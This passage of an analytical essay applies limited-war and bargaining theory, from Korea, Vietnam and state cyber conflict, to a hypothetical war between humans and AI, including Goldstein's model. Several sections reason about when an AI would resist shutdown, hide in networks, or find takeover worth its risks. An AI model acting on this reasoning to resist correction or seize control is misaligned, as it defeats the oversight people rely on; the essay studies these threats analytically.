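*Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), by the political scientist Austin Carson, argues that secrecy of this kind can create lasting limits. Carson extended the argument in a book, which Shulsky reviewed for the US Naval War College in *Secret Wars* (2019). Secrecy keeps hawkish publics in both countries from demanding victory by any means, so leaders have more room to settle. A government that keeps its intervention quiet also shows its rival that it wants the conflict to stay limited.

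Concealment had opposite effects in the two Korean cases because the secrets were kept from different people. China hid its army from the American government, so the army could not deter an advance. The Soviet pilots were hidden from the public but not from American officials, who could see that the pilots stayed away from UN-held ground. Small Wars Journal (2020) notes that Carson does not apply his theory to every limited conflict or covert intervention.

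If a government caught an AI breaking a limit, it might likewise keep quiet to avoid public pressure for an all-out response. But a few officials would then decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

### Graduated pressure on North Vietnam

In Korea, each side mostly held back from things it could have done. Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in early 1965, used limited force to try to make an opponent change course. Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, calls this compellence. It means making an opponent do something, such as stop what it is already doing, whereas deterrence means keeping it from acting.

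North Vietnam was guiding and supplying an insurgency in South Vietnam, and Washington wanted the North to stop. In November 1964 a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, set out three options. The United States could continue its aid to the South and answer attacks on Americans one by one. It could apply a "full squeeze" by bombing heavily, mining harbours and resisting early negotiations. Or it could try "progressive squeeze and talk", increasing the pressure gradually while offering to stop and negotiate.

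Rosen thinks President Johnson's conduct of the war most resembled "progressive squeeze and talk". Johnson expanded the target list slowly and repeatedly paused the bombing. In 1967 he offered to end it if that would promptly lead to productive talks.

American leaders meant each round of bombing to show commitment while leaving North Vietnam enough to lose that it would want to avoid the next round. They also kept the pace gradual to show China and the Soviet Union that the United States did not intend to destroy the North.

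Officials did not expect bombing to cripple the insurgency. In May 1964 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the plan under discussion would not seriously reduce communist capabilities but might have some effect on Hanoi's will. That November Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, complained that colleagues were giving too much thought to damage and "not enough to the signal we wish to send".

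Accounts differ on how much of this came from Schelling. History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War* gives him a crucial part in forming the strategy. Daniel Ellsberg (1970), who had worked on Vietnam and the Cuban missile crisis for the government, thinks it highly unlikely that officials consciously applied the theory. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, he points out that Rostow and General Maxwell Taylor had proposed coercing the North as early as 1961, and suggests instead that theorists and officials shared the same assumptions.

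He also finds strong signs that officials drew on the Cuban crisis of 1962, when the United States used a blockade, a private ultimatum and a secret concession to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in both crises, had favoured the blockade as limited pressure that he could increase as needed.

### How Hanoi read the bombing

Some of the signals were probably too subtle for Hanoi to read as intended. Just before the first marines landed at Da Nang in 1965, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, tried to send a lighter airborne brigade instead. The Pentagon's history of the war infers that he thought the marines' heavy equipment would suggest they had come to stay. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, later claimed that McNaughton had also opposed bombing unfinished anti-aircraft missile sites because he thought the sites were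 a political gesture. Rosen warns that Westmoreland seems to have heard this second-hand.

These were poor signals by Schelling's standard, because the difference between types of infantry is much less obvious than a river or a ban on gas.

The larger messages were unclear too. In 1964 the United States warned Hanoi, publicly and privately, to stop supplying the insurgents. Infiltration grew, and the United States did nothing about it. It bombed the North after the Tonkin Gulf incident in August, but presented this as a reply to attacks on Americans. Then it did not respond when insurgents attacked American planes at Bien Hoa and an officers' billet in Saigon. Johnson also won re-election by a large majority against an opponent who advocated bombing.

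Ellsberg believes Hanoi reasonably concluded that political constraints would limit American escalation. North Vietnam's leaders could see that American voters did not want a large war in Asia, and that they could make such a war long and expensive. Washington thought gradual escalation showed control and warned of worse to come, but to Hanoi it could look like evidence of the constraints that would prevent anything worse. This is an informed guess about Hanoi's thinking, which Ellsberg made from the American side without North Vietnamese records.

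RAND's study *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, the two sides can disagree about whether a step counts as escalation. If they do, one side can still use a ladder like Kahn's to plan, but not to predict how the other will view the next rung.

Even a clear signal would probably have failed, because the stakes were so unequal. Ellsberg's term "critical risk" means how likely punishment must seem to the threatened side before it will give in. As a simplified example, suppose the Soviet Union would lose 20 by removing its missiles from Cuba and 100 in a war. It should then give in if it thinks the chance of war is above 20%. Now suppose Hanoi's leaders would lose 90 by abandoning the struggle in the South, and 60 from bombing that wouldn't stop them from winning.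 They should then hold out even if they are certain that the bombs will fall. These numbers are invented, but Ellsberg judged that the actual bombing had essentially no chance of making Hanoi give in.

The threat over Cuba was also easier to believe. Americans saw the missiles as a direct danger, and U.S. officials believed they could quickly destroy the missiles if the Soviet Union refused to remove them. Moscow could comply without endangering its survival. In Vietnam, the United States had no comparable way to enforce its demands, and Hanoi's leaders saw the struggle as vital.

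A demand that an AI accept being shut down or having its goals changed might resemble the demand on Hanoi more than the one on Moscow. If the AI cared more about its goals than about the computers people could take from it, taking the computers a few at a time would give it little reason to comply and more time to prepare.

### Rosen, Lebow and the defence of the theory

Rosen argues that limited war theory encouraged American leaders to think about bargaining when they should have been thinking about how to fight. In 1961 and 1962, officials discussed how to beat a guerrilla army, including the need for night patrols and the misuse of air power, but by 1964 they were discussing signals. In Rosen's view, this focus on signals distracted them from military measures that might have worked, led them into a course they knew the public might reject, and let them put off risky decisions.

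Johnson also kept close control of the fighting to stop the war from spreading. By 1968 Westmoreland needed special permission to use anti-personnel artillery rounds to defend the base at Khe Sanh, although Washington had never given him a clear mission.

Rosen does not think that removing every restriction would have won the war, and he doubts that the full bombing campaign the military wanted would have ended it on terms favourable to the United States. He also finds that one firm limit helped. When Johnson finally capped troop numbers at about 525,000, Westmoreland began a serious programme to prepare the South Vietnamese army to take over. Rosen objects mainly to using force as a message, and much less to limits themselves.

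The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2006) makes a more basic objection in *Reason Divorced from Reality*, arguing that people can recognise a signal or a reference point only in context, which depends on their history, culture and past dealings with each other. He thinks Schelling mistook the outlook of microeconomics and Cold War America for universal reasoning, and so misrepresented the bargaining over both Cuba and Vietnam.

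Schelling had partly anticipated this when he wrote that prominence depends on who the people are. But a government can accept that culture matters and still not know what a particular enemy will notice.

Defenders of the theory can reply that Washington misapplied it. Schelling wrote that compellence needs a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". Rolling Thunder had none, and according to Ellsberg, Washington never gave Hanoi precise demands. Lebow cites a report that Schelling recommended giving the bombing three weeks to show results, but it went on for about three years. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, likewise argues that token force rarely coerces and that a powerful state can fail if it misjudges how much its opponent has at stake.

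This defence has some force, but Ellsberg gives a reason to doubt that Washington could have followed the theory more closely. Officials disagreed about what to demand and how much it was worth. Many could support "progressive squeeze and talk" because it left open what the talks would be about and when they would start. A deadline and a list of demands would have exposed the disagreement, and a better understanding of Schelling's theory would not have resolved it.

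The United States still showed restraint after coercion failed. Ellsberg wrote in 1970 that it had still not destroyed Hanoi or Haiphong, mined Haiphong's harbour, bombed the dikes, invaded the North or used nuclear weapons. Pyongyang, by contrast, had been destroyed in the Korean War.

North Vietnam could not bomb American cities, so these limits did not depend on the threat of retaliation in kind. Ellsberg attributed them partly to fear of war with China or the Soviet Union and partly to the divisions that harsher attacks would have caused at home and among allies. He also suspected that Johnson and his main advisers did not feel justified in doing to the North Vietnamese what the United States had done to Germany and Japan.

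## Restraint in cyber conflict between states

The Yalu River was a boundary that both sides in the Korean War could recognize, but computer networks have few such borders. An attacker in one country can break into a machine in another without anyone crossing a border, and can route the attack through computers in several more. The victim may not notice for months, and may then be unsure who was responsible. An AI in conflict with people would probably do much of its fighting through computer networks too, which makes cyber operations between states (breaking into an opponent's computers to spy, disrupt or do damage) the closest human precedent.

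Rival states carry out such operations all the time. So far, none is known to have started a war between them.

### The record from Stuxnet to 2026

Stuxnet, the best-known cyber operation to have done physical damage, was a computer worm that interfered with the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It had been operating for months before security researchers identified it in 2010. Iran did not respond with military force. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) cites one explanation, from Jon Lindsay, that the physical effects did not last.

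Iran and the United States kept attacking each other's networks. *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) counts 20 cyber conflicts between the two countries from 2000 to 2016, in which Iran launched 13 operations and the United States 7.

After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump decided against airstrikes. According to C4ISRNET's *Why Trump may have opted for a cyberattack in Iran* (2019), several news organisations reported that the US military had instead launched cyberattacks on the computers that control Iranian missile launches and on an intelligence group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Valeriano and Jensen think the cyber operations gave Trump a way to respond without killing people or backing down completely.

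Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* calls this kind of operation an "accommodative signal", meaning one that mixes resolve with reassurance. Cyber operations make poor threats because they seldom hurt enough and revealing a capability may let the target defend against it. China had a similar reason not to reveal its hidden army in 1950. But an operation that does little harm can show that the attacker does not want a larger fight.

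The crisis of June 2019 did not become a war, but this is weak evidence that the cyber operations calmed it, since Trump had already rejected the airstrikes. The operations did not make Iran stop, either. In July, *Iran Crisis Moves Into Cyberspace* (Loudermilk, 2019) noted reports that Iranian government hackers were stepping up their espionage against American organisations. By October the US administration was reportedly considering another round of digital retaliation, this time for a drone strike on Saudi oil facilities. The Washington Post described these plans and quoted Valeriano and Jensen's conclusion from a wider study: "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them."

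Other cases fit this pattern. In *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (March 2022), Healey observed that no state had yet answered a rival's cyberattack with physical force, though he warned that this could change. Schneider's 2026 review covers research on large sets of cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, war games and surveys. None of these four kinds of evidence links cyber operations to more violent crises, and some suggests they can make a crisis more stable.

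Most of the evidence for restraint in cyber conflict comes from relatively calm times. Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, accepts that cyber operations rarely cause escalation in day-to-day competition, but he told Gambrill and Schroeder (2022), in *Assumptions and hypotheticals*, that there was no evidence of the same restraint in a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, from the Biden years, points out that no one had seen such operations in a crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect depends on the situation, so an operation that might release pressure when relations are calm could set off a conflict when they are tense.

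### Agreed competition

States may have tacitly agreed to keep cyber conflict below the level of armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, base this claim on Herman Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits without necessarily discussing or fully understanding them. The two sides may not intend to keep the limits permanently, and the rules need not be the same for both. Each side learns what the other will tolerate through repeated interaction.

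Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have accepted two bounds on cyber operations. The lower bound is doing nothing, and the upper bound is just below an operation with effects equivalent to an armed attack. States compete continuously between the two.

The way networks are built gives states a reason to keep cyber conflict below the level of war. On land, at sea and in the air, borders keep states apart in peacetime, so contact is occasional and a state can advance its interests by holding forces in reserve and threatening to use them. Networks keep states in constant contact. A state can steal designs, money or personal data in many small operations, and the gains may eventually add up to a shift in national power. If a state can gain this much without a war, it has little reason to risk one.

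Fischerkeller and Harknett claim only that states understand the bounds and are still working out what is acceptable within them. This does not imply that the United States has consented to Chinese theft of intellectual property, Russian interference in its elections or North Korean abuse of the SWIFT banking system. They want the United States to speed up the process through "persistent engagement", which means continually disrupting opponents' campaigns instead of waiting to punish them. This is tacit bargaining in Schelling's sense, but it consists of thousands of small moves instead of a few large ones.

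The upper bound is a poor one by Schelling's standard, because "equivalent to an armed attack" is a matter of degree, more like "some gas" than "no gas". NATO has said since 2014 that its collective defence clause, Article 5, applies to cyberspace, but its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, refused in 2022 to tell potential adversaries exactly when an attack would trigger it. A vague threshold may make an opponent more cautious, but the opponent may also cross it without knowing.

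NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, shows how victims can preserve such a limit. Fischerkeller notes in Gambrill and Schroeder's collection that some people think the economic damage was severe enough to amount to an armed attack. NATO's cyber defence centre said a state was most likely responsible, but it did not name Russia and called for an international investigation. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following year, and neither used force. Like the German generals after the gas attack at the Jaslo bridge, they had grounds to say the other side had broken the limit but did not treat it as broken.

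Fischerkeller and Harknett do not think the agreement is secure. A state could try to make very disruptive operations seem normal, or could misjudge what another will accept. If one state keeps gaining from the competition, a declining rival may also decide to escalate to armed conflict while it still can. The constant small gains that give states a reason to stay below the upper bound could eventually cause such a power shift.

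### Weak weapons

States may also be holding back because cyber weapons are not very effective. Erica and Shawn Lonergan made this argument in a 2019 article and in their 2023 book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. An operation with strategic effects is hard to plan, may not work, and usually does limited harm to its target. Access to an enemy's network is also valuable for spying, and a state that uses it to do damage may lose that access. Secrecy also helps prevent escalation, because a government that can plausibly deny an attack, or ignore one, has more time to let a crisis cool.

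If the Lonergans are right, states may show restraint without any agreement. In the repeated game, weak weapons lower T, the payoff for breaking the limit alone, as supply problems did for gas. A side may then hold back even if it faces no threat of retaliation.

The uneventful record fits both explanations, so the best test is a case where the supposed agreement could not apply. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine comes close. Russia was already attacking Ukraine with missiles and tanks, so it had no reason to keep its cyberattacks on Ukraine below the level of armed attack. Yet Lonergan (2022), in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, describes the role of cyberattacks in the war as negligible and says this should not be surprising. The case favours the weak-weapons explanation, though good Ukrainian defences could have produced the same result.

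Both explanations can be partly true. A state may find its cyber weapons too unreliable for war and very useful for theft, which gives it two reasons not to escalate. But restraint that depends on weak weapons would not survive the arrival of better ones, whereas an agreement could.

The Lonergans make an exception for attacks that touch nuclear forces. Schneider attributes the danger to how the networks are structured. If a few central hubs carry most of the traffic, an attacker can be fairly sure that disabling them will cripple the whole system, and may be tempted to strike first. If nuclear and conventional forces share a network, an attack meant for the conventional forces can look like an attempt to disarm the nuclear ones. She thinks the most dangerous attacks are those that make leaders distrust their own data.

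Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, warn that a state could misread an intrusion meant to collect intelligence as preparation for an attack, and strike first. An intruder may use the same methods and enter the same systems for either purpose.

### How people react to a cyberattack

The upper bound in agreed competition depends on an attack's effects. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the public judges attacks only by their effects or also cares about the means. They had earlier described the experiment on the political science site Good Authority, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering threatening to answer major cyberattacks with nuclear weapons.

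Kreps and Schneider recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each participant read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. Kreps and Schneider also varied the severity of the consequences, such as the financial cost or the number of casualties, so they could compare reactions to attacks that did the same harm by different means.

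When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with airstrikes was:

- 42% after a cyberattack
- 55% after a conventional attack
- 62% after a nuclear attack.

The gap between a cyberattack and a conventional attack with the same death toll was 13 percentage points. Kreps and Schneider suggest possible reasons. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, since none had happened. They may doubt that anyone can be sure who did it. The deaths would also come days after the attack, once the power or water had failed, and with no visible bombing.

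The experiment has limits. Respondents were members of the public, who don't order airstrikes, and they were reacting to a short description. Because the researchers divided them among many scenarios, each percentage comes from only a fraction of the sample. Support of 42% for bombing another country is also still high.

However, other work supports the same conclusion. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a separate crisis experiment with 800 respondents from the same labour market. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive escalation. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, accepts Kreps and Schneider's finding but says the reason for it is unclear, partly because cyber and conventional terrorism seem to have similar psychological effects.

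If people react to means as well as effects, the more natural threshold may be between using code and using bombs. Like the rule "no gas", it marks a difference in kind. The drawback is that an attacker who killed people through a network could expect a milder response than one who killed the same number with missiles, and so might be less afraid to attack.

### Violations that go unnoticed

The repeated-game condition for poison gas assumed that each side sees every violation. In cyber conflict, victims miss some violations, so the model here assumes that the victim detects each one with probability *m*. The payoffs T, R and P and the weight on the future, *w*, mean the same as before.

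A side that violates the limit once gets T immediately. With probability *m* the other side finds out, and both get P in every later round. With probability 1 − *m* it does not, and both go on getting R. The violation is therefore worth, on average,

T + *w*[*m*P + (1 − *m*)R] / (1 − *w*).

Restraint is worth R / (1 − *w*), and is at least as good as the violation when

***m* ≥ (T − R)(1 − *w*) / (*w*(R − P)).**

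The required detection rate rises with the immediate gain from a violation, T − R. It falls when the violator cares more about the future or loses more in each round of punishment. The same condition applies to a side that plans to keep violating the limit until the other side catches it.

With the payoffs used for gas (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), the right-hand side becomes (1 − *w*)/*w*. If *w* is 0.9, *m* must be at least about 0.11, so the victim needs to catch only one violation in nine. If *w* is 0.6, *m* must be at least about 0.67, or two in three. If *w* is 0.5, the victim must catch every violation, and if *w* is any lower, even catching every one is not enough.

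A patient opponent may therefore keep to a limit even when it would usually get away with breaking it. But this result assumes that punishment lasts forever once the victim detects a violation, that there are no false alarms, and that the victim can't tell from its own losses that something is wrong.

At *w* = 0.9, the required detection rate rises from 0.11 under permanent punishment to about 0.58 if both sides return to restraint after two rounds of punishment. The higher figure is probably more realistic, because states generally go on dealing with each other after a cyberattack.

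False alarms also weaken restraint. If an innocent side has a 5% chance of being blamed in each round, permanent punishment will end restraint after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody breaks the limit. Holding back is then worth less because punishment may come anyway. With the same payoffs and *w* = 0.9, the required detection rate rises to about 0.21.

In practice, *m* depends on whether the victim notices an intrusion, can identify the attacker and is willing to respond. If it notices half of all violations and can identify the attacker in half of those, *m* is at most 0.25. That is enough at *w* = 0.9 if punishment is permanent, but far too low at *w* = 0.6.

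Doubt about the culprit seems to discourage retaliation. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people who chose between responses to hypothetical attacks. The intelligence agencies' certainty about the culprit varied. For example, they might be 70% certain that China was behind one attack and 40% certain that Britain was behind another. Respondents were less supportive of retaliation when the agencies were less certain.

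A government may be certain who attacked it and still struggle to prove it. Kurt Sanger, another contributor to Gambrill and Schroeder's collection, points out that publishing the evidence can expose its source. Justin Key Canfil, in the same collection, is less worried. He argues that governments have become better at identifying attackers and more willing to name them, and that suspicion is enough for a state to respond, without courtroom proof. Responding on suspicion raises *m*, but presumably also raises the number of false alarms.

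### An opponent with no territory

People dealing with a hostile AI would face the same detection problems. They might not know that it had entered a system, or whether it was gathering information or preparing to do damage. They might also have trouble telling its work from a human attacker's or another AI's. If the AI expected to become much more powerful, its *w* would be low, so people would have to catch more of its violations just when it was getting better at hiding them.

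States show restraint in cyber conflict partly because an operation that went too far could provoke a missile strike on their territory and citizens. When the United States attacked Iranian computers in 2019, both governments knew that it could have sent aircraft instead. An AI has no territory or citizens to attack. People could threaten its data centres, but they might not know which ones it was using, and they would often be threatening their own property.

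Cyber conflict is also only one part of a larger rivalry between states. A state can lose access to an enemy's network, or even have part of its own disabled, and still survive. An AI might depend on networks for everything it does. People could see shutting it out of a set of computers as a modest response, well below any threshold that matters, while the AI could see the same act as an attempt to destroy it.

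The weak-weapons explanation is not very reassuring for conflict between humans and AI. Planning a serious cyber operation has required scarce experts and a lot of time. An AI could need much less of both, and AI agents had already broken into outside organisations' systems by 2026. Like an intelligence agency, an AI might still hesitate to do damage that would reveal its access to a useful system. But it would then have a reason to stay hidden in more and more systems, and people who found it there could reasonably suspect that it was preparing an attack.

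Dependence on the same infrastructure might restrain both sides. Schneider cites Lindsay and Joseph Nye for the idea that states hold back partly because civilian and military systems rely on each other, so an attacker can't be sure of hurting only its enemy. An AI that needed the public power grid and commercial data centres would have a similar reason not to wreck them. That reason would disappear if the AI acquired its own power supply and hardware.

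## Goldstein's model of a war between humans and AI

Goldstein's paper on war between humans and AI, published in *AI & Society* online in July 2025 and in print in January 2026, is the fullest application of limited war theory to AI. He asks why the two sides would fight and whether they could keep the fight limited. The possibility that an AI would have no territory or citizens is central to the paper. He generally assumes that both sides pursue their goals rationally, so the danger he describes doesn't depend on a reckless AI or a panicking government.

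### Why both sides should prefer a deal

Goldstein builds on the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why rational governments fight when fighting always costs something. In one of his examples, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Each would gain $30 on average by fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

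In Goldstein's version, A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a proportion *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If A has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A will accept any share above 0.4. B also wants at least 0.4, so it will concede up to 0.6 to A. In general, both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share lies between

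***p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).**

Goldstein's preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is B's own payoff from war.

The gap between the two limits is always *d*, the amount that war would destroy. If A's chance of winning falls to 30%, the shares both sides would accept run from 0.24 to 0.44, and the gap is still 0.2. Becoming weaker therefore gets A a worse deal but does not by itself cause a war.

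A side has reason to threaten war when it holds less than it could expect to win by fighting. Goldstein, quoted in The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, thinks AIs would reach this point when they controlled enough resources for their chance of success to outweigh the advantage humans have from designing them to be shut down.

An AI that owned nothing might prefer war much sooner. In Goldstein's formula, a side that loses a war gets zero, so an AI that already had zero would prefer war to the status quo however small its chance of winning. Fearon instead subtracts the cost of war from each side's payoff, whether it wins or loses. With a cost of 0.2, an AI with nothing would prefer war only if its chance of winning were above 20%. Fearon's version seems more accurate if a defeated AI would lose something it valued, such as its continued operation.

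Fearon's result also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking. He thinks leaders normally prefer half of what is in dispute to an even chance of all or nothing, because they want to keep their territory and power. We can't assume this about an AI. Suppose an AI valued each share of the resources by its cube, so that having all of them was worth eight times as much to it as having half. If it had a 50% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the resources, it would refuse any share below about 0.635. Risk-neutral humans would offer no more than 0.6, so the two sides could not agree on a split.

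The sides must also be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, since they can add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. A dispute over an AI's off switch may be harder to divide because the settlement would shift power, as the next section discusses.

Peace looks much less likely if humans cannot offer the AI anything. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* includes a model in which an AI receives a fixed reward in every period. It can obey humans and face a constant risk of shutdown, or it can take over, which always succeeds. If the risk is 1% per period and the AI values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's, obedience is worth about 50 periods' reward. Takeover is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses by attacking, so it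 will attack unless it would lose more than about 49 periods' reward.

That result relies on takeover never failing. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would need about a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile. Humans in this model also cannot offer to reduce the risk of shutdown in return for good behaviour. In Goldstein's model, the AI can lose and the humans can make an offer, which is why peace starts out as the better option for both.

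### Disagreement about who would win

A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. Let *a* be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *h* the human estimate of the AI's chance. The AI insists on at least *a*(1 − *d*), while the humans concede at most 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*). No share satisfies both if the AI's minimum is above the human maximum, which happens when

***a* − *h* > *d* / (1 − *d*).**

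If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the humans think the AI has a 40% chance, the AI will accept no less than 0.56 of the resources, but the humans will give up no more than 0.52. If the AI's estimate were 60%, it would accept 0.48 and they could make a deal.

The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about their chances of winning and still reach a deal. If war would destroy 10% of the resources, a disagreement of just over 11 percentage points is enough to prevent a deal. If it would destroy half or more, no disagreement is large enough to prevent one.

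Goldstein gives several reasons to think the odds would be unusually hard to judge. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Researchers understand little about how AI systems arrive at their plans, and the systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. The two sides might fight mainly over information and computer networks, too fast for any person to follow the decisions. States can often study earlier wars with the same enemy and estimate its weapons spending, but the first war between humans and AI would have no such precedent.

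Goldstein recognises that two sides can find the odds hard to judge and still agree on them, and adds reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyse the same data differently. People who are used to obedient AI may think they are certain to win. Either side may also bluff, which probably works better when nobody has a good estimate to check the bluff against. In the example, humans who were certain of victory would concede no more than 0.2, and an AI that gave itself more than a 25% chance of winning would refuse that offer.

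Two of these reasons are hard to reconcile with his assumption that both sides are rational. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they don't, either one has information the other lacks or at least one is reasoning imperfectly. Human overconfidence may well be a real danger, but it would cause war through a mistake in reasoning, so it doesn't show that two rational sides would fight.

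Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay go further in *Mutual optimism and war* (2007), arguing that if both sides are willing to fight, each should infer that it has overestimated itself or underestimated its opponent, and both should settle. Goldstein cites this paper when he discusses overconfidence, though its main result counts against his argument.

Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's result depends on two implausible assumptions: that one side can impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting, and that nothing in the crisis can change the terms of peace. They use a standard bargaining model without these assumptions to show how rational sides can end up at war.

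In an AI version of that model, humans offer the AI a share, and the AI either accepts it or fights. The AI knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance of winning. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong AI therefore expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2, so those are the smallest offers they will accept.

If the humans offer 0.6, they are sure of peace and keep 0.4. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they get a war worth 0.2 to them. Suppose they think the two are equally likely. The low offer is then worth 0.5 on average, so rational humans will make it and accept an even chance of war. They should make the high offer only if they think the AI is strong with a probability above

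**(*s* − *w*) / (*s* − *w* + *c*),**

where *s* and *w* are a strong and a weak AI's chances of winning, and *c* is the two sides' combined cost of war. Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the possible strengths were further apart, at 80% and 20%, it would rise to three quarters.

The less humans know about an AI's strength, the more tempting it is for them to gamble on a low offer. This supports Goldstein's concern about measuring AI capabilities better than his point about different ways of reasoning does. But the argument requires the AI to know its own strength better than humans do, and the AI would also find it hard to judge a kind of war that nobody has fought.

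The AI cannot solve the problem just by saying how strong it is. Like China's warnings in 1950, such a claim is unconvincing if a weak side could make it too. Fearon adds that even a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, may leave some risk of war.

### A game about keeping the war limited

If the two sides do fight, Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination game, of a type that game theorists call a stag hunt. The payoffs are the same for both sides, so one side's are enough to show how it works:

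| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **This side fights a limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **This side fights a total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best if both accept limits. But if one side expects the other to fight without limits, it should do the same, because a payoff of 0.1 is better than zero. Mutual limited war and mutual total war are therefore both stable.

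In the repeated game used earlier for poison gas, a side gained in the short run by breaking the limit, so restraint depended on the threat of retaliation. In Goldstein's game, attacking a restrained opponent yields 0.3, less than the 0.4 from continued restraint. Neither side needs to threaten the other, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back.

Let *x* be the probability one side assigns to the other holding back. For that side, a limited war is worth 0.4*x* and a total war is worth 0.3*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), so a limited war is worth more only if *x* is above 0.5. A side that had no idea what to expect, and so set *x* at 0.5, would be indifferent between the two.

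A small change in the payoffs upsets this balance. Suppose that a side that holds back while the other attacks gets −0.2 instead of zero, perhaps because it loses things that were not part of the original dispute. A limited war is then worth 0.4*x* − 0.2(1 − *x*), and a side should hold back only if *x* is above 0.75.

In the notation used for gas, with S for the payoff of a side that holds back while the other attacks, the condition is

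***x* > (P − S) / (R − T + P − S).**

The required confidence also rises as T, the payoff from attacking a restrained opponent, gets closer to R. If T were 0.38 instead of 0.3, with S back at zero, a side would need to be about 83% confident. If T were larger than R, no amount of confidence would be enough in a single round, and restraint would again depend on the threat of retaliation.

Much therefore depends on the figure of 0.3, which is only illustrative. It implies that a surprise attack on a restrained opponent still wastes more than it gains. That may be wrong if one side could disable the other with its first strike.

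It is also hard for either side to become confident by reasoning alone that the other will hold back. Humans might be willing to hold back but suspect that the AI doubts they will. They would then expect it to attack, so they would attack first. A focal point can stop this chain of doubts.

Goldstein doesn't connect the two models, but their numbers are compatible. Mutual limited war leaves the sides with 0.8 between them and mutual total war leaves 0.2, so limited war destroys 20% of the pot and total war destroys 80%. If both sides expected a total war with even odds, they would both accept any deal that gave A a share between 0.1 and 0.9, and no disagreement about the odds could rule out a deal. If they expected a limited war, the range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6.

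Reliable limits could therefore make a war more likely to start. Schelling had a similar worry about wars that look easy to contain. But on these figures, compared with an even split, each side loses 0.1 in a limited war and 0.4 in a total one, so war would have to become more than four times as likely for the limits to do more harm than good.

### The missing focal points

Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs would struggle to find limits that each expected the other to respect. Human armies have used limits such as rivers, shorelines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives. Goldstein argues that such limits often need some symmetry between the sides. Schelling had asked whether a side could respond in kind when the other crossed a threshold, or whether the equivalent step would be unavailable or meaningless to it. In 1962 the US defence secretary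 Robert McNamara proposed aiming at enemy forces instead of cities, partly because this would give the enemy a strong incentive to spare American cities.

Goldstein goes through the usual limits and finds no clear AI counterpart for any of them:

- Any general-purpose AI might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians. Humans would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians.
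- AIs may have no cities, farms or homes. The data centres they run on may be inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill people.
- AIs may have no territory with a border to stop at. Distance also weakens an army, which helps to keep the peace between states on different continents, but it has no obvious equivalent in a conflict with AI.
- Biological weapons might not harm an AI, and nuclear weapons might be no worse for a system spread across many computers than other weapons. Rules that single out these weapons would then mean little to it.
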